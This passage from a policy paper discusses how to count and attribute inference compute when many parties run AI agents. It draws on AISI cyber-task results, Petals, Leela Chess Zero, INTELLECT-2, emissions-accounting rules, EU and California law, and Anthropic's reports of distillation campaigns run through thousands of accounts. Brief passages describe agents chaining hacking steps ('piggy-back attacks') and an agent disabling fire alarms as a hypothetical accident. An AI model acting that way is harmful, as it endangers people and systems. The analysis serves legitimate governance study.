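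What the runs achieve together also depends on how similar the parties' copies are. If everyone runs the same weights on the same input with random sampling turned off, a thousand runs yield little more than one. If the parties have fine-tuned their copies, added tools or phrased the task differently, one copy may succeed where another is bound to fail. Parties who have each adapted the agent may therefore achieve more together than one party repeating the same run, even if they never share results.

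### Tasks that need one long run

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) distinguishes sequential scaling, which lengthens a single line of reasoning, from parallel scaling, which produces several independent samples. The formula describes only parallel scaling. It takes p as given, but p may depend on how much compute each run receives and may be zero below some minimum.

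The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has found such a minimum. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a simulated network attack called The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model AISI tested could finish it with a budget below 30 million tokens. The invented agent processes only 10 million tokens in a run. On a task with the same minimum, a thousand parties could each run the agent once and process 10 billion tokens in total with no chance of success, while a single run of 30 million tokens might succeed.

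Longer tasks generally need larger token budgets. AISI compared the time a skilled human needs for each of 289 cybersecurity and software tasks with the fewest tokens any tested agent had used to solve it. Agents use thousands of tokens on tasks that take a person a minute, millions on hour-long tasks, and billions on week-long tasks. Because this pattern holds even for the successful runs that used the fewest tokens, AISI suggests that the work itself requires a minimum number of tokens. It also says that individual tasks vary widely around the trend and that the minimum may change as models improve.

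AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes earlier tests with the security company Irregular. About 8 per cent of AISI's tasks were solved only after the institute raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the token budget increased the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Runs with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average. The samples were too small to estimate the success rates precisely, and AISI warns that the result may not hold outside cybersecurity.

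AISI illustrates why budgets matter with a model that might solve 5 per cent of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million. Those averages aren't enough to work out what 25 parties with 2 million tokens each would achieve together. If every run had an independent 5 per cent chance of solving each task, at least one party would solve a given task 72 per cent of the time, far more often than the single long run. If every run solved the same 5 per cent of tasks, the 25 parties together would still solve only 5 per cent. To tell which case is closer to the truth, a regulator needs success rates for individual tasks and for runs of different lengths.

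Sharing results can greatly reduce the compute needed for a task made of dependent steps. Suppose a task has ten steps and the invented agent gets each right half the time. A run succeeds only if all ten are right, which happens once in 1,024 runs, close to the p of 0.001 used above. Parties working in isolation would need about a thousand full runs on average. If they could check each step and pass on the correct result, each step would take two tries on average. The whole task would then take about twenty tries, which use about as much compute as two full runs, or roughly one five-hundredth of what the isolated parties need.

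Parties can sometimes pass on results without knowing each other. In tests of AI agents' hacking ability by the research organisation RAND, one model used the progress a different model had made, which saved time and money. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls these "piggy-back attacks". A computer that one agent has broken into can stay open to the next one, so parties who never communicate may together complete a chain of steps. Dependent steps can therefore be divided between runs whenever an earlier result survives for a later run to use.

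### Splitting one budget ten ways

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI (2026), reports the experiment closest to the case of the ten parties. The researchers tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. They ran each model several times on every task, then used the records to compare one run with a whole token budget to ten independent runs with a tenth of it each. The ten runs counted as solving a task if any of them did.

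| Benchmark | Total budget (tokens) | Average score, one run | Average score, ten runs | Budget at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medicine) | 10 million | 0.501 | 0.784 | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 5 million | 0.417 | 0.606 | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 10 million | 0.657 | 0.720 | 5 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 30 million | 0.673 | 0.701 | 23 to 30 million |
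| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 10 million | 0.625 | 0.653 | 9 to 10 million |

With the full budgets, ten separate runs did at least slightly better than the single run on every benchmark. With smaller totals, the single run did better on the last three, where an agent uses tools in a working environment and has to make some progress on a task before it can solve it. On SWE-Bench Pro, 10 million tokens are more useful in one run than in ten, while on HealthBench they are much more useful when divided.

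The comparison gives the ten runs together the same token allowance as the single run, but they may not use the same number of tokens. Many unsuccessful runs ended early because the model kept giving the same answer. When the models received no feedback on their answers, this ended 98 per cent of runs on Humanity's Last Exam and all runs on HealthBench. Part of the advantage of ten runs in those tests probably comes from using tokens that the single run left unused.

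Splitting also helped newer models less. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten runs than with one. The test used only twelve problems from that benchmark, so one or two could have changed the result, but the advantage of ten runs fell with release date on all five benchmarks. If that continues, the same total compute will achieve more in one party's hands than spread over many.

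Longer runs do not always improve results much. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved FrontierMath results by an average of 11.7 percentage points, though the gain varied greatly between models. On SWE-Bench Pro, raising it from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points. No single conversion rate between short and long runs would fit all these tasks.

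### Who gains from a success and who bears the risk

Counting a task as solved when any run solves it assumes that somebody can pick out the successful run. This is easy for proofs in Lean, because a computer checks them. For other work, picking out the right answer can be harder than producing it. Brown and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer competition mathematics problems repeatedly. At least one answer was right for 82.9 per cent of the problems with 100 attempts at each, and for 98.4 per cent with 10,000. They then tried to pick the right answer automatically, by majority vote or with a second model trained to score answers. A majority vote cannot find a correct answer that appears once among thousands of wrong ones, and their best result with any method rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent over the same range.

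Automatic tests of software are better but imperfect. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3 per cent of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that sometimes passed and sometimes failed the same solution. On 35 of 122 CodeContests problems, the tests rejected solutions that the benchmark listed as correct. Checking may improve. In a small pilot by McFadyen and colleagues, a language model choosing among a run's answers recovered much of the performance otherwise lost on some benchmarks.

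Recognizing a success matters even more when the parties are unaware of each other. If one of the ten parties solves the task but doesn't notice, nobody benefits. If it notices but tells no one, the other nine are no more capable than before. Accidents are different because an agent that switches off the fire alarms puts people in danger whether or not its owner notices.

The following table applies the earlier invented rates, one success in 1,000 runs and one broken constraint in 5,000, to 1,000 independent runs:

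| | One party makes all the runs | Ten parties share and recognise results | Ten parties do not know of each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given party obtains a solution | 63% | 63% | 9.5% |
| Chance that somebody's run produces a solution | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| Chance of at least one broken constraint | 18% | 18% | 18% |

The first row measures pooled capability, which depends on whether the parties cooperate. The last row measures society's joint exposure to accidents, which does not depend on cooperation unless the parties use their contact to stop early or warn each other. Ten strangers therefore expose everyone else to as much accident risk as one party making all the runs, but each stranger has a lower chance of success than that party. A regulator worried about accidents has reason to add up strangers' runs, but using that total to judge what a particular party can do would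 overestimate it, because that party never sees the results of the others' runs.

Blind spots affect accidents too. If all copies share a flaw that only certain conditions trigger, the chance of any accident is lower than the formula gives for the average rate, but accidents are more likely to occur together. Suppose 10,000 runs take place under the same conditions, which are equally likely to double the invented accident rate or reduce it to zero. The chance of at least one accident falls from 86 to 49 per cent. The average number of accidents is still two, so when any occur, the average is about four.

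Deliberate misuse has features of both cases. If the ten parties are criminals looking for a way into a hospital's computers, each has a 9.5 per cent chance of finding one, but the hospital faces a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them will. If one succeeds and publishes the method, the other nine can use it without making another run.

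## Attributing compute when the parties work together

Parties who share results can each benefit from compute the others used, so no party's own records show what it can achieve. But parties usually need some way to organise their cooperation, such as a server that hands out work or an agreement about who gets the results, and a regulator may be able to use this to trace the compute. Osogami thinks a central controller can track what all its agents do, and that agents collaborating without one should tell each other about their actions. His proposal counts actions rather than FLOP, but compute accounting requires information to be shared in the same way.

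Compute is easy to attribute when the same person ran the computation, knew how much compute it used in total and could have stopped it. In Petals, Leela Chess Zero and INTELLECT-2, three projects that rely on volunteers or other outside contributors, different people fill these roles.

### Petals: one run on many machines

Petals lets people use a language model that is too large for their own computers. Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues (2022) demonstrated it with BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters. At the usual 16-bit precision, BLOOM fills 352 gigabytes of memory, or 44 graphics cards with 8 gigabytes each. Compressing the weights to 8 bits halves the number of cards to 22.

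A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. In Petals, each volunteer's machine is a server that holds a few consecutive layers. The person who wants to use the model runs a small program called a client, which looks up the numbers that represent a token, sends them through a chain of servers that together hold every layer, and uses the final result to choose the next token. The person running the client is therefore the party, and the volunteers are the hosts.

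Each token takes about 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP by the two-FLOP rule. If 22 servers share the work equally, each performs about 1.6 × 10^10 FLOP per token, and the client's computer does very little. Most of the work is 8-bit integer arithmetic, which a rule written only in FLOP might not count.

The client's user can count the tokens and estimate the run's total compute. A volunteer sees only the work done on their own layers, mixed with work for other clients. In one test by Borzunov and colleagues, eight clients used the same 12 servers at once, and each ran only about 20 per cent slower than it would have alone. The user's estimate can be too low if a server drops out, because the client then sends all the earlier inputs to a replacement, which repeats work the old server had already done.

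No participant needs to know the total across all clients. Servers announce which layers they hold and how fast they are in a directory spread over the participants' machines, and the public Petals health monitor displays this information. One listing has eight servers, the fastest with about 14 times the throughput of the slowest. The listing shows the network's capacity, as an inventory of chips would, but not how much anyone used. Private networks of servers don't appear on the public monitor.

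Only the client's user can reliably stop a run. A volunteer can switch off a server, but the client then looks for another one. If every server holding certain layers disconnects, the remaining servers can switch to those layers.

Borzunov and colleagues suggest rewarding volunteers with points they could spend on faster service. A record of points earned and spent would come close to compute accounting, since it would cover both hosts and users. But they propose the points as a way to attract volunteers, and the system they describe works without them.

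Petals was also slow. Running BLOOM on 14 servers in Europe and North America, it produced at most 0.83 tokens per second for a single user, so generating 10 million tokens would take about 140 days. A smaller model would run faster, but in 2022 anyone who could rent a data-centre chip had little reason to use Petals to hide a large run.

### Leela Chess Zero: many searches, one trainer

Leela Chess Zero comes closer to Osogami's example of several entities running the same agent with Monte Carlo tree search. Its developers started it in 2018 as an open-source counterpart to AlphaZero, which DeepMind had trained by having it play against itself. DeepMind had used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to produce the games. Leela's developers had no comparable hardware, so they asked volunteers to help produce theirs.

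Each volunteer's computer downloads the current neural network and uses it to play games against itself. For every move it runs a tree search, in which the network evaluates positions and guides which moves to explore. The computer uploads the finished games to a central server, and the project trains the network on them and releases a new version. The volunteers pool their results through this training, not through a shared search tree, so a volunteer who joins later starts with a network trained on everyone's earlier games.

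Volunteers perform the inference, and the project's own machines do the training. The server's operators can see how many games each account has sent. To estimate the compute, they would multiply the number of positions searched by the FLOPs needed to evaluate one position with the network in use at the time. The two-FLOP rule for tokens would not apply, because a chess network evaluates positions, not text.

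The organisers can end the joint effort by refusing new games or stopping the training, but anyone could still run Leela because its code and networks are public. A chess player who uses Leela at home to analyse a game sends nothing to the server, so even a perfect count of the volunteers' games would cover only the inference used to improve the network.

### INTELLECT-2: paying contributors and checking their work

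Prime Intellect, a company that develops tools for decentralised AI, applied a similar division of labour to a language model. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company used reinforcement learning to further train QwQ-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The tasks came from a set of 285,000 mathematics and programming problems.

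At each step, outside contributors downloaded a recent version of the weights and generated answers on anything from consumer graphics cards to data-centre machines. The company's own cluster then trained on 4,096 answers, 16 for each of 256 problems, and sent out new weights.

Jaghouar and colleagues report that inference took about 4.5 times as much compute as training, so the contributors supplied roughly four-fifths of the total. This is surprisingly high. Training usually takes about six FLOP per parameter per token and inference about two, so training would have used three times as much compute as inference if the cluster had trained once on every token the contributors generated. The reported ratio implies that they generated 13 or 14 tokens for each one used in training, unless the figure measures the capacity of the chips rather than the operations they performed.

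Some of the contributors' work went unused. If all 16 answers to a problem were right, or all were wrong, the cluster discarded them, because the method learns from differences between answers. The cluster also usually rejected answers generated with outdated weights. A regulator who estimated the contributors' compute from the answers used in training could miss more than 90 per cent of it.

The company did not trust contributors to do the work honestly, so it ran several checks:

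- *The right model.* The contributor's software recorded a fingerprint of the model's internal state every 32 tokens. A validator ran the finished text through the model again and compared the fingerprints, which can be up to 100 times faster than generating the text.
- *A complete answer.* Contributors could save compute by cutting answers short. An answer had to reach the maximum length or end with a stop marker to which the model gave a probability above 10 per cent.
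- *No cheaper substitute.* If a smaller model had written the text, the larger model would find many of its tokens unlikely.
- *The assigned problems.* A formula based on the contributor's address, the training step and the number of earlier submissions determined the problems, so contributors could not choose easy ones.

If a file failed validation, the system penalised the contributor and removed it from the pool. Validation typically took less than a minute, partly because validators checked only a random sample of the submitted data.

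These checks prevent contributors from claiming work they didn't do. A party subject to a cap would instead want to report too little. A regulator could use the fingerprints to confirm that a declared answer came from the declared model, but would need another way to find runs that nobody reported.

Prime Intellect was in a good position to estimate the total compute. Its central software, the orchestrator, showed which machines were active and gave access to their logs, and a shared ledger recorded each contributor's work under a cryptographic address. But an address does not identify a person or company. The acknowledgements thank some contributors by username, such as "plaintext_cap" and "toptickcrypto", and a regulator would need more identifying information to send them a notice.

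The company could also have stopped the project by withholding tasks or new weights, whereas a contributor could only withdraw. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, cite INTELLECT-2 as part of a trend towards collectively trained models that no single party can halt, which they call the "No-Off Problem", a term from earlier work. INTELLECT-2 depended on one company's cluster and orchestrator, so the term fits what such projects may become better than it fits INTELLECT-2 itself. Jaghouar and colleagues plan to replace the central coordination with a peer-to-peer system. If they succeed, there may no longer be anyone who knows the total compute used or can stop the project.

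### Four attribution rules

Return to the ten parties that each make 100 runs of the invented agent. Each uses 8 × 10^19 FLOP, and together they use 8 × 10^20. Suppose they now work on a shared project, one of them coordinates it, and a law caps compute at 10^20 FLOP per party. Whether anyone has broken the law depends on how the regulator attributes the compute:

| Rule | Compute each party answers for (FLOP) | Parties over the cap | Sum of the reports (FLOP) |
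|---|---|---|---|
| The coordinator answers for all | Coordinator: 8 × 10^20; others: 0 | 1 | 8 × 10^20 |
| Each party answers for its own part | 8 × 10^19 each | 0 | 8 × 10^20 |
| Each answers by its share in the project (one holds 40%, nine hold 6.7% each) | Largest: 3.2 × 10^20; others: 5.3 × 10^19 each | 1 | 8 × 10^20 |
| Every party answers for the whole | 8 × 10^20 each | 10 | 8 × 10^21 |

**The coordinator answers for everyone's compute.** The regulator then deals with one party and gets the right total. This suits INTELLECT-2, where the company assigned the work, checked it and could end it. It would also suit Leela Chess Zero for its training games. The public Petals network has no comparable coordinator, and each user directs their own runs.

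The rule is fair only if the coordinator can see and control what the others do. Reid and colleagues point out that when several organisations deploy agents in a shared environment under agreed rules, no single organisation controls the whole. Such a coordinator might have to answer for runs that a partner concealed. Making coordinators liable also gives projects a reason to have no coordinator, or to appoint a company with no assets.

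**Each party answers for its own part.** A regulator can check this against the records of individual parties and hosts, and no party has to answer for another's work. But if the cap applies to each party, a project can grow without limit by adding members. The ten parties each stay 20 per cent below the cap, although their project used eight times the compute allowed to one party. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, warn of the same problem in training, where decentralised methods make it easier to split compute to avoid rules. They conclude that this makes it more important for compute providers to know who their customers are.

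It is also unclear which compute counts as a party's own when it uses other people's hardware. Suppose one person uses a much faster version of Petals for a single project of 8 × 10^20 FLOP, spread equally over ten volunteers' servers. If each person is responsible for the compute their hardware performs, each volunteer is responsible for 8 × 10^19 FLOP and the user for almost none. If each person is responsible for the runs they start, the user is responsible for all 8 × 10^20 FLOP. The second rule makes more sense for a cap on agents, because the volunteers did not choose the task and may know nothing about it. Their records would still be useful for checking the user's report.

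**Each party is responsible for compute in proportion to its share in the project.** A share could be a portion of the funding, the votes or the rights to the results. In the invented project, any party with more than one-eighth of the shares exceeds the cap. The advantage is that a funder is responsible for some of the compute even if it owns no hardware and starts no runs. The partners can avoid a breach by dividing the shares equally among eight or more of them, or by giving shares to friends who do nothing. The rule makes little sense for volunteer projects, whose members usually hold no shares.

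**Each party is responsible for all the compute.** This rule reflects the benefit of cooperation, because each party that shares and recognises results is as likely to obtain a solution as if it had made all the runs itself. It also gives partners a reason to monitor one another. But it would be harsh on someone who contributed one run out of a thousand and who might be unable to find out the total. For example, a volunteer for the Leela chess project could be in breach because of the many games strangers had played.

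If all ten parties report the whole project and the regulator adds up the reports, the total is 8 × 10^21 FLOP, ten times the real figure. To avoid this, the regulator has to recognise that the ten reports cover the same compute, so the reports need a common project number and a list of members. The regulator can't rely on matching totals, because two projects may use the same amount of compute and partners may estimate the same project differently.

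A common project number would also let the regulator combine the rules. Each party would report only the runs it started, along with the project number for each run. The regulator could then add the figures by party without counting anything twice, or by project to find the partners' combined use. The law would still have to specify whether ten partners may use 10^20 FLOP between them or 10^20 each, since a combined total of 8 × 10^20 would exceed the first limit but not necessarily the second. The partners would also have to disclose that they were working on the same project.

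### How companies share out greenhouse gas emissions

Companies face a similar problem when they jointly own a power station or factory. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a widely used standard for corporate emissions reports, lets them choose between two methods. Under the equity-share method, a company reports emissions in proportion to its economic interest in the operation. Under the control method, it reports all emissions from operations it controls and none from those in which it has an interest but no control. Control can mean directing the operation's financial policies or running it day to day.

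Suppose a plant emits 100 tonnes, and company A owns 60 per cent and runs it while company B owns the rest. If both use equity share, they report 60 and 40 tonnes. If both use operational control, they report 100 and 0. If A uses operational control and B uses equity share, their reports add up to 140 tonnes. If they swap methods, 40 tonnes go unreported. The standard warns of this risk and encourages partners to agree on a method.

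The control method resembles holding the coordinator responsible for all the compute, and equity share resembles attribution by share in the project. A regulator that wanted a usable total of inference compute would have to prescribe one method for everyone. The comparison is less helpful for volunteer projects, because company registers and contracts usually show who owns or runs a plant, while a Petals server may belong to someone known only by their machine's address. Emissions reports also aren't usually used to decide whether each owner has stayed within its own limit. If every party has a compute cap, the attribution method also determines whether anyone has broken the law.

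### What existing rules provide

Legislators have already had to deal with joint work, but mainly on developing models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain whom the Commission regards as the provider of a model. The provider has most of the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

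Under the European Commission's indicative criterion, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The model must also be able to perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission gives an example of a model trained only to play chess, which falls outside the rules even if its training took 10^24 FLOP. Leela's volunteers could therefore contribute any amount of compute without making the project a provider of a general-purpose model.

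When different organisations develop a model for a consortium, the Commission comes close to making the coordinator answer for all of them. The provider is typically the coordinator but may be the consortium itself, depending on the case, according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*. This determines who has the duties of a provider, but it does not make the other members responsible for a share of the compute.

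The European rules can also count one party's inference as another's training compute. Because synthetic data generation counts towards the 10^25 threshold, the training compute of INTELLECT-2 would include the compute that contributors used to generate answers, although each contributor only ran inference. The provider would then need compute figures for machines it didn't own. Prime Intellect could have estimated them from its logs, but a developer who bought a dataset from a stranger might not be able to.

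The guidelines also cover people who modify an existing model. Under their indicative criterion, a modifier becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, a law firm's summary, notes that such criteria are not a full method for deciding when a modification creates a new model. The invented model took 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the threshold is 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The fine-tuning run that gave a party new weights in the earlier example took 2.4 × 10^17 FLOP, about one five-millionth of that threshold.

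The criterion also applies to each modifier separately. Suppose ten parties modify the invented model in turn, each using 30 per cent of its original training compute and passing the result to the next. Together they add 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, bringing the total to 1.44 × 10^25, which is past the systemic-risk threshold. None of the ten becomes a provider under the one-third criterion alone. The Commission may designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, but it would first have to notice the chain of modifications.

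California's SB 53 combines the revenue of affiliated companies, but not their compute. It defines affiliates as persons that control one another or are under common control, directly or through intermediaries. Some of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. This prevents a company from avoiding the revenue test by moving its income to a subsidiary. The separate compute test, set at 10^26 operations, includes any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. Independent companies that cooperate under a contract aren't affiliates, and the law does not add up the compute they use to run an agent.

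*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) counts several legal entities in a formal partnership as one developer, to stop partners from dividing a model's development between them. The paper proposes that the developer count all the compute that went into the final system, including data preparation and the training of any "teacher" model whose outputs it used. The developer would have to submit an itemised report that an auditor could check, explaining any estimates and exemptions.

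If the same definition applied to inference, ten parties with a formal partnership would count as one, and their combined 8 × 10^20 FLOP would exceed the cap. Without a partnership, they would count as ten separate parties, each below the cap, even though they could do the same work. The definition would therefore give them a reason to avoid written agreements. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that detailed standards would still have to deal with crowdsourced and federated development. In INTELLECT-2, for example, contributors registered with the project and received rewards for valid work, but it is debatable whether this made them partners, suppliers or neither.

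Some of Casper and colleagues' other principles would help a coordinator more directly. A developer that pays to use someone else's closed model usually cannot know how much compute each query took, so they would let it make a reasonable estimate, for example from the market price of compute. They also recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, because auditors can check the price of a purchase even when the amount of compute is unknown. A coordinator could roughly estimate its partners' compute in the same way.

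They would exempt the compute used to create openly available resources, partly because records of it are often poor. The total for INTELLECT-2 could then exclude the training of QwQ-32B. To prevent abuse, they suggest that the exemption not cover resources the developer itself released recently, for example within the previous six months. Two developers without a formal agreement could still pass a model back and forth through public releases, and neither would have to count the other's compute.

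All these rules cover producing or changing a model. Casper and colleagues exclude operations from their definition of development, the Commission's criterion for modifiers refers to training compute, and SB 53 counts the compute used for training and later modifications. If the ten parties only run the invented agent and never train anything on its outputs, none of these rules requires anyone to count their 8 × 10^20 FLOP.

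## Collecting and adding records when the parties do not know of one another

Partners on a shared project can give a regulator a project number and a list of members, but parties who do not know of one another have neither. If a thousand such people each run the invented agent once, they use 8 × 10^20 FLOP in total, but nobody has calculated that figure. To find it, a regulator would have to obtain a record from each host, link each record to an agent and a party, remove duplicates and add up the rest.

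Suppose 600 of the thousand parties send requests to companies that host the model and charge by the token. Another 300 rent chips from a cloud company and install the model themselves, and the last 100 run it on their own machines.

### Obtaining a record from each host

Companies that charge by the token already keep much of what a regulator would need. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviewed what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon offered customers in May 2026 and rated twenty ways of governing AI at inference. Six of them are forms of monitoring:

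| Mechanism | What the provider would record | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Token accounting | Tokens read and written in each request | Deployable now |
| Reasoning and cache accounting | Tokens spent on the model's internal reasoning, and tokens reused from a cache | Deployable now |
| Region records | The region that received and routed the request | Deployable now |
| Account identity and request tracing | The account that sent the request | Deployable now |
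| Workload classification | Which parts of the model the request activated, as a clue to the kind of work | Two to three years away |
| Power and cost monitoring | The energy each request used | Speculative |

"Deployable now" means that at least one major provider already runs the underlying technology commercially, not that the records would satisfy a regulator. Ansari assigned the ratings alone, and a second rater who checked seven of the twenty agreed exactly on five. The rating for token accounting is hardly in doubt, though, because all four providers bill by the token.

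Region records are of limited use because they show where a request entered the provider's system, but not which chip processed it. Anthropic's region setting has only two values, "us" and "global", and OpenAI's standard platform has no regional monitoring of its own. A request can start in one country, go to a provider based in a second and run in a data centre in a third, so a regulator may not know which foreign authority to ask for the record.

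Records also expire. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps the logs it uses to detect abuse for 30 days by default, and some customers can arrange for it to keep nothing. Google's standard period is 90 days. A regulator trying to reconstruct a year's use might find the bills but not the requests behind them.

For the 300 parties who rent chips, the cloud company has a record of how long each customer had a chip, but it may not know how many tokens the customer processed or whether the customer was running a language model. Suppose each party rents one chip for three hours, and the chip is rated at 10^15 FLOP per second. The chip could have performed 1.08 × 10^19 FLOP in that time, more than thirteen times what the run used. For all 300 parties, the upper limit is 3.24 × 10^21 FLOP, four times the true total for all thousand parties.

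No host reports on the 100 parties who use their own machines, because each of them is their own host. Ansari concludes that an open-weight model on a private computer gives a shared monitoring system no information to use. Hu and Rong give the example of an ordinary small desktop computer, a Mac Mini, running a compressed model with 27 billion parameters. If all the parameters are active, processing 10 million tokens takes 5.4 × 10^17 FLOP, about two-thirds of the compute in the invented run. The site that supplied the model may have a record of the download, but that record does not show whether or how often the owner ran the model.

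Hu and Rong also describe markets such as Akash and io.net, where anyone can sell computing time and software matches buyers with sellers. Some platforms combine such markets with sealed hardware that prevents even the machine's administrator from observing the computation. On those platforms, even a host willing to cooperate could report little more than that its chip was busy.

After this step, the regulator in the invented example has token counts for 4.8 × 10^20 FLOP and a very loose upper limit for the rented chips, which actually performed 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP. The remaining 8 × 10^19 FLOP, used by people running the agent at home, is missing. The regulator does not know that this is a tenth of the total, because the other records do not show how many such people there are.

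### Many parties running one agent

A token record identifies the model that answered a request, but usually not the agent, because the agent's other parts may be on the customer's own computer. A regulator could require every request to carry the agent's name, but users of open-source agents can easily change the name.

OpenClaw, an open-source program that became popular in early 2026, turns a language model into a personal agent that can use its owner's files, accounts and messaging apps. The owner chooses the model, which may be commercial or an open-weight model running on the owner's machine, and the agent keeps its memory in local files. Agents that share the OpenClaw name can therefore have different models and memories. In January 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a discussion site where these agents could post and people could watch.

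In February 2026, the security company Wiz reported that Moltbook's database, which it had found exposed, listed about 1.5 million registered agents and about 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents per owner. Wiz also found that one person could register large numbers of agents automatically and that the site did not check whether an account belonged to an AI system, so the number of agents actually running was probably much lower. The number of owners is a better guide to how many parties were involved, but it leaves out everyone who used OpenClaw without joining the site.

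For compute accounting, it makes more sense to treat these owners' copies as many agents than as one, because a single total for OpenClaw would mostly measure how popular the program was. The owners ran much the same program, but a copy connected to a leading commercial model can do things that a copy connected to a small local model cannot, and each copy acts on its own memories and instructions. Hu and Rong point out that changes to the surrounding software can turn one model into thousands of agents that behave differently. They also note that anyone can alter a program like OpenClaw and release the result, as the makers of a variant called Nano Claw did. Of the tests of sameness discussed earlier, only the one based on a shared store would group the Moltbook agents together, since all of them could read and write on the same site.

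The hypothetical agent is an easier case because its thousand copies share the same weights and software. Even so, a company hosting the model could not tell the agent's requests from those of customers using the same model for something else.

### One party behind many accounts

The providers' records link each request to an account, which is not the same as a party. Anthropic has disclosed several large campaigns in which, it says, Chinese AI companies used thousands of false accounts to collect answers from its model Claude and train their own models on them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, attributed over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts to three companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, described campaigns by seven companies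 and gave totals for five:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

These are Anthropic's own figures, and it has a commercial interest in the matter. Eastland reports in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model* (Bloomberg) that Alibaba had no comment on an earlier version of the accusation. None of the figures can be converted to FLOP, because Anthropic gives neither the length of the exchanges nor the size of its models.

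The traffic from any one account could look ordinary. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. A single run of an agent may involve thousands of inferences, so the average account was no busier than a customer who runs an agent once a day. A per-account limit low enough to catch the campaign would also have obstructed ordinary customers.

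Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns to particular companies with high confidence. It could compare accounts because all of their requests reached its models. In some of the cases it reported in February, other companies had seen the same activity on their platforms. A regulator who received only a total from each account could not have compared the accounts this way. If a party spread its accounts over several hosts that did not share information, each host would also have less to compare.

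One account can also carry requests from several parties. According to Anthropic, some accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because several organisations bought access from the same resellers. In a separate case, for about three weeks, criminals used an access key stolen from one company to attack others. A register organised by account would have attributed that compute to the company whose key was stolen.

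A regulator can therefore mistake one party for many, or many parties for one. Suppose the law caps each party at 10^20 FLOP, and a register shows a thousand accounts, each with one run of the invented agent. If one party holds all the accounts, it has used 8 × 10^20 FLOP, eight times the cap. If a thousand strangers hold one account each, the register shows the same amounts, but each party has used less than 1 per cent of the cap.

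The regulator could look for accounts that behave alike. Anthropic lists large volumes of highly repetitive requests, aimed at a few of a model's abilities, among the signs of a campaign. But strangers who install the same open-source agent may also send similar requests, because the agent supplies the same instructions to everyone. Similarity is stronger evidence of a campaign when the accounts also share a means of payment or synchronize their activity. A rule that merged similar accounts without such evidence could hold each of a thousand hobbyists responsible for what the others did.

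### Asking hosts to identify their customers

Banks have to check who their customers are, and several proposals would extend this duty to companies that rent out computing power. In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued that the US government should require these checks of cloud companies whose customers develop advanced AI. Ansari thinks the same companies could identify customers for inference, since they often provide the hardware for both development and inference, but adds that nobody has worked out how to do this in practice.

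The US Commerce Department proposed a rule along these lines in January 2024. It would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report those who trained large AI models that could assist malicious cyber activity. The department had not issued a final rule when, a year later, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for the training reports. The identity checks were based on an older order from January 2021. Even under the proposed rule, renting chips only to run an existing model would not have triggered a training report.

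The customer behind a large training run is far easier to identify than the parties running an agent. A training run of 10^26 FLOP occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, and the customer usually negotiates a contract for them. The hypothetical agent could complete 125 million runs with the same compute. Those agent runs might come from one company or from millions of people, and software would send most of the requests without anyone watching.

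The relative cost of checking a customer's identity differs just as much. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, another invented figure, one run of the agent costs about $7. A $50 identity check is trivial next to a training contract worth millions, but it costs about seven times as much as the run. A host needs to check each customer only once, so the expense is reasonable for customers who stay for years but hard to justify for someone who wants to try an agent for an afternoon.

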